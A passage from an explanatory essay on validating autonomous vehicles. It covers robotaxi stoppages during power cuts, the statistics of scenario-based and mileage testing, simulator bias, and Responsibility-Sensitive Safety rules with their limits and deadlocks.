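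If the cause was a lost connection, a tester could have found the vehicle's part in the failure with one car, by cutting the link during an ordinary drive and watching where the car stopped. Whether the car passed would then depend on the oracle. A car standing in a traffic lane hits nobody, so it would pass a collision check. Other drivers ran into the back of some of the stopped cars in Wuhan, but under fault rules like the one in the Tongji University experiment, a stationary robotaxi would not be blamed. To catch this failure, the oracle has to count stopping in a traffic lane as a failure in itself.

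Testing one car cannot show how many others depend on the same server, whether they would block the same junction if it failed, or how long staff would need to clear them. To find out, the operator has to simulate a server outage across the whole fleet on the city's road network and rehearse the recovery with real staff.

### A queue for help

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, which could happen without any car losing contact. Some cars waited where they stood, and Waymo eventually paused the service.

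In March 2026, San Francisco officials held a hearing on the December power outage. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each. According to The Voice of San Francisco, just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stoppages as cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

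Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. A simple calculation, in which the other figures are invented, shows why a service can work well for months and then fail quickly. Suppose all 70 are on duty and each request takes one minute, so they can answer at most 70 requests a minute. If each car in the dark area drives for five minutes between requests, the assistants can keep 350 cars moving while they help another 70. With up to 420 cars, hardly any have to wait. With 600 cars, about 180 are stopped at any moment, waiting for help, many of them at junctions.

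In a scripted test at a dark junction, a single car would probably have passed, since it would have asked for help, received it within seconds and crossed. The tester could have learned more by withholding the answer. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, had asked what a Waymo car does in that situation. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that the industry's definition of a safe stopped state should exclude stopping in some places. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

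Both explanations fit the facts. More staff would have shortened the queue, and cars that waited at the kerb would have made it less harmful. Finding the staff shortage requires a load test that sends the staff as many requests as the whole fleet would generate in a blackout. Unsafe waiting can be found with one vehicle, by having the remote assistant not respond for a long time.

Waymo responded partly by sending every car information about power cuts so that it crosses dark junctions more decisively. If this change makes the cars cross slightly too readily, the whole fleet will do so in the next blackout. The new version therefore also needs the ordinary single-vehicle tests at dark junctions, with other drivers who do not stop when they should.

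### Gridlock and floods

Other stoppages in San Francisco came from conditions that affected many cars at once. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic on 4 July 2026. A scripted run that lasts seconds or minutes cannot empty a battery, but a simulation of one car in gridlock for several hours could. To learn how many cars would need a charger at the same time, the operator would also have to simulate the rest of the fleet and the chargers.

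*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm in November and caused traffic jams, and that the company paused its service again. Testing one car on a flooded track would show whether the software recognises deep water and turns back in time, but not whether the dispatch system keeps sending cars down a street where the first one is already stuck.

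## What can a long run of passed tests prove?

A vehicle may pass all of the thousands or millions of scripted tests its developers run before release. To predict from these results how often it will fail on the road, a tester also needs to know how often each kind of situation occurs there, and has to assume that other road users will behave as they did in the tests.

### Adding up the risk

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the overall probability of failure as a weighted sum over scenario types:

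θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

Here wᵢ is the share of real situations that belong to type i, and θᵢ is the probability that the vehicle fails in a situation of that type. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or any other event the tester wants to count. The table uses invented figures.

| Scenario type | Share of real situations | Probability of failure | Failures per billion situations |
|---|---|---|---|
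| Following another car | 90% | 1 in 10 million | 90 |
| Another car cuts in | 9.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 990 |
| A pedestrian runs out | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

The pedestrian contributes almost half of the risk despite appearing in one situation in a thousand. Myers and Saigol use the same relationship to set targets, dividing the tolerable rate of an outcome by how often the scenario type occurs. If a regulator tolerates one serious crash per 10 million hours of driving, a situation that arises every hour may end in a serious crash once in 10 million times, and one that arises every 10,000 hours may do so once in 1,000. The rarer type therefore needs far fewer tests. However, the limit applies to each type separately, so the total tolerated risk grows with the number of types.

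Each θᵢ is a probability conditional on the road users that the tester supplied, whose behaviour the function g determines. In Baidu's tests, for example, the collision rate depended heavily on how aggressively the other road users drove. A tester who uses θᵢ to predict performance on the road therefore assumes that g produces behaviour like that of real drivers.

### Three hundred passes

If a vehicle fails each run independently with probability p, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, it passes 300 in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A tester who sees 300 passes and no failures can therefore reject a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. More generally, after n passes and no failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The three comes from the natural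 logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

A tester who wants to rule out a failure rate of one in 10 million needs about 30 million clean runs. Myers and Saigol calculate that a vehicle with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing 10 million runs without a failure, so a clean record of that length would not prove that a vehicle meets the target. A few failures would not prove that it misses the target either. The 18% chance they give for two failures in 10 million runs is the chance of exactly two, and the chance of two or more is 26%. It takes four failures in 10 million runs to reject the vehicle at the usual 5% level.

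The 95% means that a vehicle with a failure rate of 1% would seldom pass the test. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this vehicle's rate is below 1%. Estimating that chance requires Bayesian statistics, which start from an assumption about how likely each failure rate was before the test. A flat assumption, in which all rates are equally likely, again requires 300 clean runs. Jeffreys' prior, a widely used alternative that puts more weight on low rates, requires only about 192, even though the tester has learned nothing more about the vehicle. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) recommends the flat assumption until researchers agree on how to turn earlier knowledge into a better one.

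Splitting the runs among scenario types also weakens the conclusion. Suppose a tester runs 300 clean tests in each of 20 types and claims a rate below 1% for each. Each claim has a 5% chance of error, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 100%, or 64% if the errors are independent. To keep the overall chance of error at 5%, the tester must limit the chance of error for each claim to 0.25%, which takes 597 clean runs per type.

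### Why hand-picked scenarios do not count

The rule of three requires that the runs be independent and that situations occur in them as often as they do in reality. Running one test case 300 times on deterministic software gives no more information than running it once. Choosing the cases by hand breaks the second condition.

Suppose a vehicle fails half of all cut-ins from less than 5 m and handles every other cut-in. If those close cut-ins make up 4% of the real ones, it fails 2% of cut-ins on the road. Three testers each run 300 cases:

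| How the tester picks the gap | Failures | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, between 10 and 50 m | 0 | Below 1% |
| Evenly spaced between 1 and 50 m | About 12 | About 4% |
| Only below 5 m, to find weaknesses | About 150 | About 50% |

All three ran their tests correctly, and none got 2%. *Sequential Experimentation to Efficiently Test Automated Vehicles* (Huang, Lam and Zhao, 2017) points out another weakness of a fixed list, which is that a manufacturer can tune its software to the listed cases.

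Myers and Saigol therefore require the tester to draw cases within each scenario type in the proportions in which they occur in reality, but let the tester choose the number of runs per type. The tester can then run many cut-ins and pedestrian scenarios and few empty roads, since the weights wᵢ restore the real proportions afterwards. Importance sampling, which Feng and colleagues used to make dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, similarly corrects the proportions within a type. Both corrections depend on accurate estimates of how often the situations occur, and those frequencies can change with roadworks, new roads or a new city.

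### A test that can continue after a failure

A plan that requires 299 clean runs rejects many good vehicles. A vehicle that fails only 0.1% of the time has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. The *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, addresses this problem by evaluating the evidence after every run.

Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a good vehicle, which fails 0.1% of runs, from a bad one, which fails 1%, with a 5% chance of error either way. The tester keeps a ratio that starts at 1:

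1. After a pass, multiply it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, because a pass is slightly more likely from the good vehicle.
2. After a failure, multiply it by 0.001/0.01, or one tenth, because a failure is ten times as likely from the bad one.
3. Accept the vehicle when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, which is 19. Reject it when the ratio falls to 1/19. Otherwise, run another test.

With no failures, the ratio reaches 19 after ln 19 / ln(0.999/0.99) = 325.4 runs, so the tester accepts after 326 consecutive passes. Each failure raises the number of passes needed by ln 10 / ln(0.999/0.99), or about 254.

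| Failures so far | Passes needed to accept | Reject if the latest failure comes after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 580 | One failure is never enough |
| 2 | 835 | 183 passes or fewer |
| 3 | 1,089 | 437 passes or fewer |

A good vehicle needs about 400 runs on average. A fixed plan that kept both errors below 5% would take 628 runs and allow two failures.

The sequential test saves runs because it can continue after a failure. With no failures it takes 326 runs, more than the 299 of the simplest fixed plan. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at a 1% chance of accepting a bad vehicle, the sequential test needs less driving than a fixed plan that allows no failures only if the tester accepts about a 92% or higher chance of rejecting a good one. Their calculation lets the test end only at a failure. If clean runs can also end it, as in the example above, the break-even point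 is about 26%, which is the share of good vehicles that the 299-run plan rejects anyway.

The choice of the two rates also matters. A vehicle that fails 0.3% of the time has a 38% chance of passing 326 runs in a row. This is harmless if the tolerable limit is 1%, but not if it is 0.1%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore require that neither rate be worse than the limit. They found that a 2024 proposal for validating driver-assistance systems breaks this condition, so its test is shorter but too often passes vehicles slightly worse than the limit.

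### Stopping when the results look good

Testers often look at results as they come in, and without a sequential rule they can be tempted to stop at a favourable moment. Suppose a tester plans 299 clean runs, and one run fails. The tester extends the test to 473 runs and allows one failure, which would have been a valid plan if chosen in advance. After a second failure, the tester extends it to 628 runs and allows two.

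A vehicle that fails 1% of runs has a 5.0% chance of passing the original plan, 7.6% if the plan allows one extension, and 9.3% if it allows two. Each extension gives a bad vehicle another chance to pass by luck, but the stated confidence would still be 95%. Statisticians call this error *optional stopping*. Starting again after every failure is worse, because an unchanged bad vehicle has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts.

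If the developer changes the software after a failure, the new version needs its own runs. The earlier passes count statistically as those of a different vehicle, and a fix can introduce new faults. Some of the earlier evidence may still apply, but Betschinske and colleagues found no standard way to calculate how much.

### Letting the results choose the next test

On a test track, even 300 runs of each scenario type may cost too much. Huang and colleagues propose choosing each test according to the results so far. They demonstrate the idea with a car cutting in ahead of the ego vehicle:

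1. The tester runs a few cut-ins spread across the range of speeds and gaps.
2. A statistical model, borrowed from geology, predicts how close the vehicles would come in every untested cut-in. Its uncertainty grows with distance from the tested ones.
3. A program draws cut-ins as often as they occur in recordings of real driving and uses the predictions to estimate the probability of a crash.
4. The program looks for the cut-in whose result it expects to change that estimate most. The tester runs it, and the model updates its predictions.

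This avoids running cases with a predictable outcome. But the rule of three no longer applies, because the tester did not draw the cases at random. The estimate instead depends on similar cut-ins having similar results. Five of the eight autopilots in the study of rationality failed cases that were easier than ones they had passed, so a smooth prediction could miss a failure between two passes. Huang and colleagues also assume that a repeated track test would give the same result.

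*Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) covers tests of only 5, 10 or 20 cut-ins. Random sampling is nearly useless at that size, since a vehicle that crashes in 1% of cut-ins has an 82% chance of getting through 20 without a crash. Li, He and colleagues argue that choosing each case adaptively doesn't help much either, because so few runs reveal little about the vehicle. They instead use a program to choose the whole set in advance and weight each case, so that the weighted result comes as close as possible to the true crash rate for several simulated vehicles, from cautious to aggressive. This greatly reduced the error in their simulations. Their limit on the error holds only if the real vehicle behaves like a mixture of the simulated ones, and a tester who knows little about the vehicle cannot check that with 20 runs.

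### Scenarios or miles

Driving long distances samples situations as they occur, so Zhao and colleagues, led from the University of Warwick, treat mileage-based testing as random sampling of scenarios. They ask which method leaves the vehicle safer after the developer has fixed the faults the tests found, and conclude that neither always does.

A bug might cause a failure in 1% of the cases of one scenario type and never elsewhere. One tester runs 10,000 cases, sampled as often as they occur in reality, and another runs 100 cases in each of 100 types. The table shows the average remaining risk, given each tester's chance of finding the bug and assuming that the developer fixes it completely once it is found.

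| | Affected type makes up 0.1% of real situations | Affected type makes up 10% of real situations |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million situations before testing | 10 | 1,000 |
| Average after 10,000 random cases | 9.0 | 0.05 |
| Average after 100 cases of each type | 3.7 | 366 |

Testing every type equally works better than random testing if the affected type is rarer in reality than in the test plan, and worse if it is more common. The numbers here illustrate the formulas, which assume a single bug, and the paper tests no actual vehicle. But the result explains why we may learn little about safety from a long list of bugs found in scenarios. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM programs in which over 60% of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of use.

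Suppose a small number of road tests is supplemented with a large number of simulated runs. Let θˢ be the true failure rate in the simulator and θʳ the true rate on the road. The gap between the estimates of these two rates has three parts: the sampling error in the simulator, the sampling error on the road, and the bias θˢ − θʳ. More runs reduce the sampling errors, but reducing the bias requires improving the simulator.

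Their worked example, with invented figures, counts near misses. A vehicle has 17 in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The tester will trust the simulator if the probability that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points is above 95%. That probability is 83%, and doubling the simulated runs raises it only to 91%. An improved simulator then produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, which meets the criterion. The tester runs 50,000 more simulated scenarios and estimates a near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%.

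That narrow range applies only to the simulator. It does not include the 3.4% measured on the road, and the tester agreed to tolerate a difference of 2 percentage points between the simulated and road estimates, more than ten times the margin of error on the simulated result. Zhao and colleagues therefore say the tester still needs separate evidence, such as evidence about the quality of the physical models, before using the simulated figure to assess the vehicle.

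### Ways to need fewer miles

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance a manufacturer must drive before release, using emergency braking as their main example. Continental, a car-parts supplier that would benefit from shorter tests, funded the work, but the researchers still concluded that none of the ten is both fully worked out and widely accepted, and that none can completely replace road driving.

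The simplest way to reduce the required test miles is to demand less confidence, which the paper describes as a serious threat to validity unless the manufacturer can justify it. The paper states that 99% confidence takes 4.6 times as many miles as 67%, but the correct factor for 67% is about 4.2, and 4.6 is correct for 63%.

Another way to reduce the distance required is to count a more frequent event that sometimes leads to a crash. Suppose the limit is one rear-end collision from needless braking per 100 million km. Proving directly, at 95% confidence, that a vehicle meets this limit takes 300 million km without such a collision. Now suppose that a car is following dangerously close in one out of ten cases of needless braking, and that its driver fails to stop in a tenth of those cases. The vehicle can then brake needlessly once per million km and still meet the limit, which takes only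 3 million km without needless braking to prove. The hundredfold reduction comes entirely from the two assumed fractions. One of them describes how well other drivers react, so a manufacturer who takes it from simulated traffic is again relying on the traffic model.

*Extreme value analysis* estimates the probability of a crash by extrapolating from the closest near misses. Betschinske and colleagues cite studies in which its estimates matched accident statistics with much less driving than a fixed test would need, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. For scenario-based testing, they found no agreed threshold for how much of reality a set of scenarios must cover. They also doubt that anyone can write a scenario description that includes every influence on a real road.

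### The 11 billion miles

The argument for scenario-based testing has long relied on a 2016 estimate from *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety against the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At the time, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

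| What the miles would demonstrate, at 95% confidence | Distance |
|---|---|
| A death rate no higher than the human one, if nobody dies | 275 million miles |
| The death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles |
| A death rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles |

The 11 billion miles would take 100 cars about 500 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. The calculation of that distance assumes that the vehicles are exactly 20% safer than people, that the human death rate is known precisely, and that the vehicles' own death rate stays constant. About 99 deaths would be expected over those miles. If the vehicles were only 5% safer, the required distance would be 215 billion miles.

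A much safer vehicle would need far fewer miles. If its death rate were 68% below the human rate, it would need between 800 and 900 million miles, calculated with exact probabilities because the expected number of deaths is so small. A 2025 paper, *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, uses a different method and gives a similar distance of 844 million miles without a failure, for a target of 0.71 failures per 100 million miles and a safety factor of 2.

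The 68% reduction in crashes comes from the study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Deaths may not fall by the same proportion. By September 2026 the fleet had covered 271 million miles without a driver, and Waymo calculated that it had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Kalra and Paddock had estimated that detecting a 20% reduction in reported injuries would take 161 million miles. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate it would reach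 850 million miles in about three years and 11 billion in more than 50.

Results from public roads do not depend on a traffic model, because the other drivers are real. But they come from particular cities and software versions, and they are available only after release. A count of crashes involving the fleet's own cars can also miss a collision that one of them caused between two other vehicles.

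### What the traffic model cannot produce

Suppose a share u of real situations contains behaviour that the traffic model never generates. Passed tests give no information about those situations, so n clean runs support only this limit on the overall failure rate:

failure rate < (1 − u) × 3/n + u

The last term is the worst case, in which the vehicle fails whenever such behaviour occurs. If u is 0.1%, the limit is about 1.1% after 300 passes, 0.2% after 3,000 and just over 0.1% after 3 million, and further passes hardly lower it. If the vehicle fails in only a tenth of those situations, its actual failure rate is still at least 0.01%, and the tests will not reveal those failures.

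A tester can estimate u from recordings. If the model can reproduce each of 3,000 real situations drawn at random, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on u. The gap can be much larger among difficult cases. In Waymo's review, a quarter of the predicted collisions had no counterpart in its scenario collection. But recordings of only human drivers don't show how people respond to an automated vehicle that hesitates at a junction or stops astride a lane. To record those responses, developers have to put the vehicle on the road.

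With fixed scripts, u includes every situation in which another driver would have reacted to the ego vehicle, such as the left turn that makes car B brake and car C hit car B. Passing the scripted version of that turn a million times would give no information about how often such a crash happens on a real road.

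## Can the safety of a scene be inferred from rules that each vehicle obeys?

More tests cannot show how a vehicle copes with behaviour that the traffic model never produces, but a mathematical proof might. If every vehicle obeys a set of driving rules, and no two vehicles that obey them can collide, a tester can check each vehicle separately against the rules instead of simulating the whole scene.

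The best-known duties of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, proposed them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, partly because they distrusted simulators. A simulator might predict the accident rate of one version of the software to within one in a billion. A new version might, with a probability of one in 100 million, do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulated drivers don't get confused, the problem won't show up in simulation, however accurate the simulator was for the old version.

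RSS turns the legal duty of care into mathematics, starting from five rules:

- Do not run into the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on your right of way.
- Be careful where your view is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

A tester can use these rules to judge the earlier case in which the ego vehicle turned left in front of car B, B braked, and car C hit B. Suppose the ego vehicle takes two seconds to cross B's lane and clears it half a second before B would arrive. B is then 37.5 m away when the ego vehicle enters the lane. With the braking and reaction values used below, B might need 52 m to stop, so the turn breaks the rules. The tester can establish this from the positions and speeds of the ego vehicle and B, without simulating B's reaction or including C.

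RSS can treat vehicles in pairs because its basic duties only require a vehicle to slow down or stop moving sideways. A vehicle works out its duty towards each neighbour and obeys the strictest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this method would fail if a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, because it might have to brake for the car ahead at the same moment. Five vehicles form ten pairs, compared with the 255 billion test cases calculated earlier for five copies of the same software.

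### The safe following distance

For two cars in the same lane, the rear car must keep at least this distance:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_max. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last gives the front car's shortest stopping distance. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

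Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, the reaction time is 1 second, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the minimum and maximum braking rates are 4 and 8 m/s². Then

d = 15 + 1 + 36.1 − 14.1 ≈ 38 m

The rear car may drive freely while the gap is larger than d. Once the gap is smaller, the car must start braking within ρ seconds and keep braking until the gap is safe again. Before any collision there must be a moment when the gap first becomes unsafe. At that moment the gap is still just long enough for the worst case, so a car that brakes as required cannot hit the one in front.

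Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, formalised the rule for cars in one lane and proved it with KeYmaera X, a theorem-proving program. They also generated monitors, which check during a drive whether the cars still move as the proof assumes.

### Combining the guarantees

Each vehicle's safety depends on the others keeping their duties. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes this as a contract in which each driver may assume that the others act responsibly and must act responsibly in return. A proof that the whole scene is safe can use this assumption without being circular if each vehicle's safety in the next moment depends only on what the others have done so far.

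Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, apply this reasoning to a whole road network. They give each vehicle a *free space*, a stretch of its route ahead that ends no later than the nearest vehicle or the sign where it must wait. Their proof has four steps:

1. At the start, no two free spaces overlap, and every vehicle can stop within its own.
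2. During the next time step, each vehicle stays inside its free space, so none collide.
3. A vehicle extends its free space across a junction or merge point only after checking that the way is clear.
4. The new free spaces therefore do not overlap either, and the argument repeats from step 2.

The result holds for any number of vehicles. It requires a cautious check in step 3. Before merging, the ego vehicle must have

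d_a ≥ V_a × t + B(V_a)

where d_a is the approaching car's distance from the merge point, V_a is the speed limit on its road, t is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the merge point, and B(V_a) is the braking distance from the speed limit. In the earlier merging example, the ego vehicle needed 1.7 seconds and the speed limit was 50 km/h. If the approaching car can brake at 6 m/s², it must be about 40 m away. The 24 m calculated earlier was enough for the ego vehicle to get there first. The other 16 m lets the approaching car stop before the merge point.

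One of the additional assumptions that Bozga and Sifakis call mild is that a vehicle's view never shrinks as it drives. This fails whenever a lorry pulls across in front of the vehicle or the vehicle enters fog. Their proof also assumes that the vehicle perceives its surroundings correctly. Even with the proof, they recommend implementing the method and testing it in simulation.

### When somebody breaks the rules

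The two claims made for RSS are that a vehicle following its rules never causes a crash, and that there are no crashes if everybody follows them. Only the second claim covers the whole scene, and it doesn't apply once anyone breaks a rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if they close in on it. Hasuo considers zero accidents unrealistic for the same reason, particularly among human drivers. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) instead uses RSS to decide who was responsible for a crash.

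The fifth rule requires a vehicle to compensate for other people's mistakes where it can, but it does not guarantee success. The vehicle plans its escape assuming the other driver's acceleration or braking stays the same, and there may be no escape. The proof does not establish how often a vehicle avoids crashes that others start, but tests such as Waymo's simulations of responders measure this.

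Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that everybody complies. One strategy in *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) keeps a larger gap and prepares to brake moderately in case a human driver makes a mistake. In *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the automated vehicle commits to one ordering of its priorities but allows for other drivers ordering theirs in many ways. Each relaxation makes the assumptions more realistic, but the vehicle has to prepare for more kinds of behaviour.

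A vehicle can also follow the distance rule and still contribute to crashes. The rule allows the front car to brake at up to b_max for any reason, including the needless braking discussed earlier. A manoeuvre that confuses human drivers may lead them into a crash for which they are at fault under RSS, a problem that resembles Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' own objection to simulators.

Even proving that the ego vehicle obeys the rules takes work. Hasuo explains that each of a huge number of driving situations needs its own rule and proof. It is also hard to prove anything about a complex driving system that contains neural networks. A partial solution is to add a simple controller that takes over when the vehicle is about to violate a safe distance. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) develops a logic for proving that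 such arrangements are safe. The proof doesn't depend on the complex software, but it covers only situations for which somebody has written a rule.

### When the vehicle misjudges what is around it

The safe distance is only as accurate as the measurements used to calculate it. If the rear car in the example measures the front car's speed as 17 m/s instead of 15, it calculates a safe distance of 34 m, which is 4 m too short.

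Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose having at least two independent sensing subsystems detect each object. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing for a target of one death per billion hours. The rule of three shows how this could work. If each subsystem completes 100,000 hours without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 3 in 100,000 hours. At rates that low, two subsystems that fail independently would both fail in the same hour less than once in a billion hours.

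The calculation depends almost entirely on the two subsystems failing independently. If one failure in a thousand has a cause that affects both, such as dense fog, they could fail together 30 times in a billion hours. The 100,000 hours might contain no example of this.

Another approach is to include the uncertainty in the rule. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a version called PURSS, which can use a range of positions instead of a single one. If the vehicle estimates with 95% confidence that a pedestrian is between 29 and 31 m away, it chooses an action that is safe for the whole range, so the action is safe with a probability of at least 95%. This is better than treating 30 m as exact, but it doesn't guarantee safety, and 95% is far too low for a decision that a vehicle makes many times a day.

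Hidden road users require a further assumption about their speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider assuming that every hidden spot contains a car travelling at the worst possible speed, but reject this because the autonomous vehicle would drive far too defensively. The rule therefore has to include a reasonable limit on a hidden car's speed, and the guarantee doesn't cover anyone who exceeds it.

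### Brakes, tyres and ice

The safe distance also depends on how hard each car can brake. The table changes one value at a time in the 38 m example.

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 38 m |
| Reaction time of 0.3 s instead of 1 s | 21 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 26 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 41 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 52 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² | 74 m |

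If the rear car keeps a 38 m gap but the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the guarantee fails, and in the worst case the rear car hits the stationary front car at about 4.7 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off and want regulators to set the values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which defends RSS, points out that human drivers make the same kind of assumption, since nobody expects the car in front to brake like a racing car.

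Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) published one of the most detailed critiques, *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, with funding from Intel, which was then using RSS in its test vehicles. They list many things that change braking, including worn or upgraded tyres, hot brakes, slopes, bends and patches of ice that only one of the cars crosses. They calculate the safe distance for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and a front car that can brake at up to 1 g. The rear car must stay 40 m behind if it can brake at 0.6 g, but 695 m behind on ice, where it may manage only 0.05 g. No driver would leave that gap on a dry day, but a shorter one is unsafe if the car meets ice unexpectedly.

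They also found a case that the formula misses because it compares only the vehicles' stopping positions. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that can manage only 4 m/s², with the other values as before. The formula gives a safe distance of 5.9 m, but the vehicles would collide while both are still moving, at a closing speed of about 3.5 m/s. The car needs 7.5 m. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the rear vehicle's minimum braking is weaker than the front vehicle's maximum. A developer who put accurate values for both vehicles into the formula could easily violate that assumption without noticing, so Koopman and colleagues add a correction for it.

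They handle variable conditions by dividing the vehicle's operating conditions into small regions, such as dry flat roads or icy hills, and proving a safe distance for each. This allows shorter gaps in good conditions. The remaining uncertainty is whether the vehicle has recognised which region it is in, so somebody still has to test how often it mistakes ice for wet tarmac.

Large safe distances also reduce the number of cars a road can carry. Mobileye's follow-up, *Vision Zero* (2019), argues that safety need not reduce traffic flow. If every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the safe distance at 15 m/s, a lane carries about 1,250 cars an hour with a reaction time of 1 second and about 2,080 with 0.3 seconds. The argument is therefore more convincing for automated vehicles than for human drivers. Reaction time also matters for driving software that runs outside the vehicle, to which *Extending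 Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the rules. In the 38 m example, an extra delay of a tenth of a second adds 2.6 m to the safe distance.

### Who goes first

On parallel lanes, the car behind is normally responsible for the gap, but at junctions the duties depend on priority. RSS gives priority to one route, for example because of a stop sign or a green light, and requires vehicles on the other route to be able to stop before entering the priority route. A vehicle with priority must still brake for a car that is already stuck in the junction, if it has room to do so. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there are no collisions on parallel lanes, and say it is easy to verify that the same proof covers junctions.

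Bozga and Sifakis also give a rule for a junction where every entrance has a stop sign, so no route has priority. A vehicle may go only if the junction is clear and it stopped earlier than every other waiting vehicle. If two vehicles stop at exactly the same time, neither may go. The proof assumes this never happens, and they suggest a fixed order of entrances as a tie-breaker.

Measurement errors make the problem more likely because they can cause it without an exact tie. Suppose two vehicles stop 0.1 seconds apart, and each can misjudge the other's stopping time by 0.2 seconds. If each concludes that the other stopped first, both wait. If each concludes that it stopped first, both go, and the rule no longer prevents a collision. Breaking ties by a fixed order of entrances solves this only if both vehicles agree on what counts as a tie.

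### Safe but stuck

RSS rules out crashes but does not guarantee that vehicles make progress. Computer scientists call a guarantee that something bad never happens a *safety* property, and a guarantee that something good eventually happens a *liveness* property. A stationary car satisfies the following-distance rule indefinitely, and RSS forbids it to start moving while the gap ahead is unsafe.

Vehicles that obey the rules can block each other. *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (2018) describes four vehicles that enter a junction from different directions, each needing the space that another occupies. None can move, although none has hit anything. Bozga and Sifakis likewise warn that excessive caution can produce deadlocks. A vehicle that stops at a yield sign when the main road is clear is safe, but it holds up everyone behind it.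 The deadlocks that Cheng and colleagues found between copies of the same software, and the robotaxis that blocked streets in San Francisco, show that this is also a practical problem.

Researchers have proved progress only under additional conditions. *Rules of the Road* (2020) proves that every vehicle eventually reaches its destination if all of them follow the same protocol, the vehicle that has waited longest goes first, and traffic is sparse enough that no closed loop of road fills up. The last condition is necessary because if cars fill all four streets around a city block and each waits for the one ahead, even the car with priority has no space to move into.

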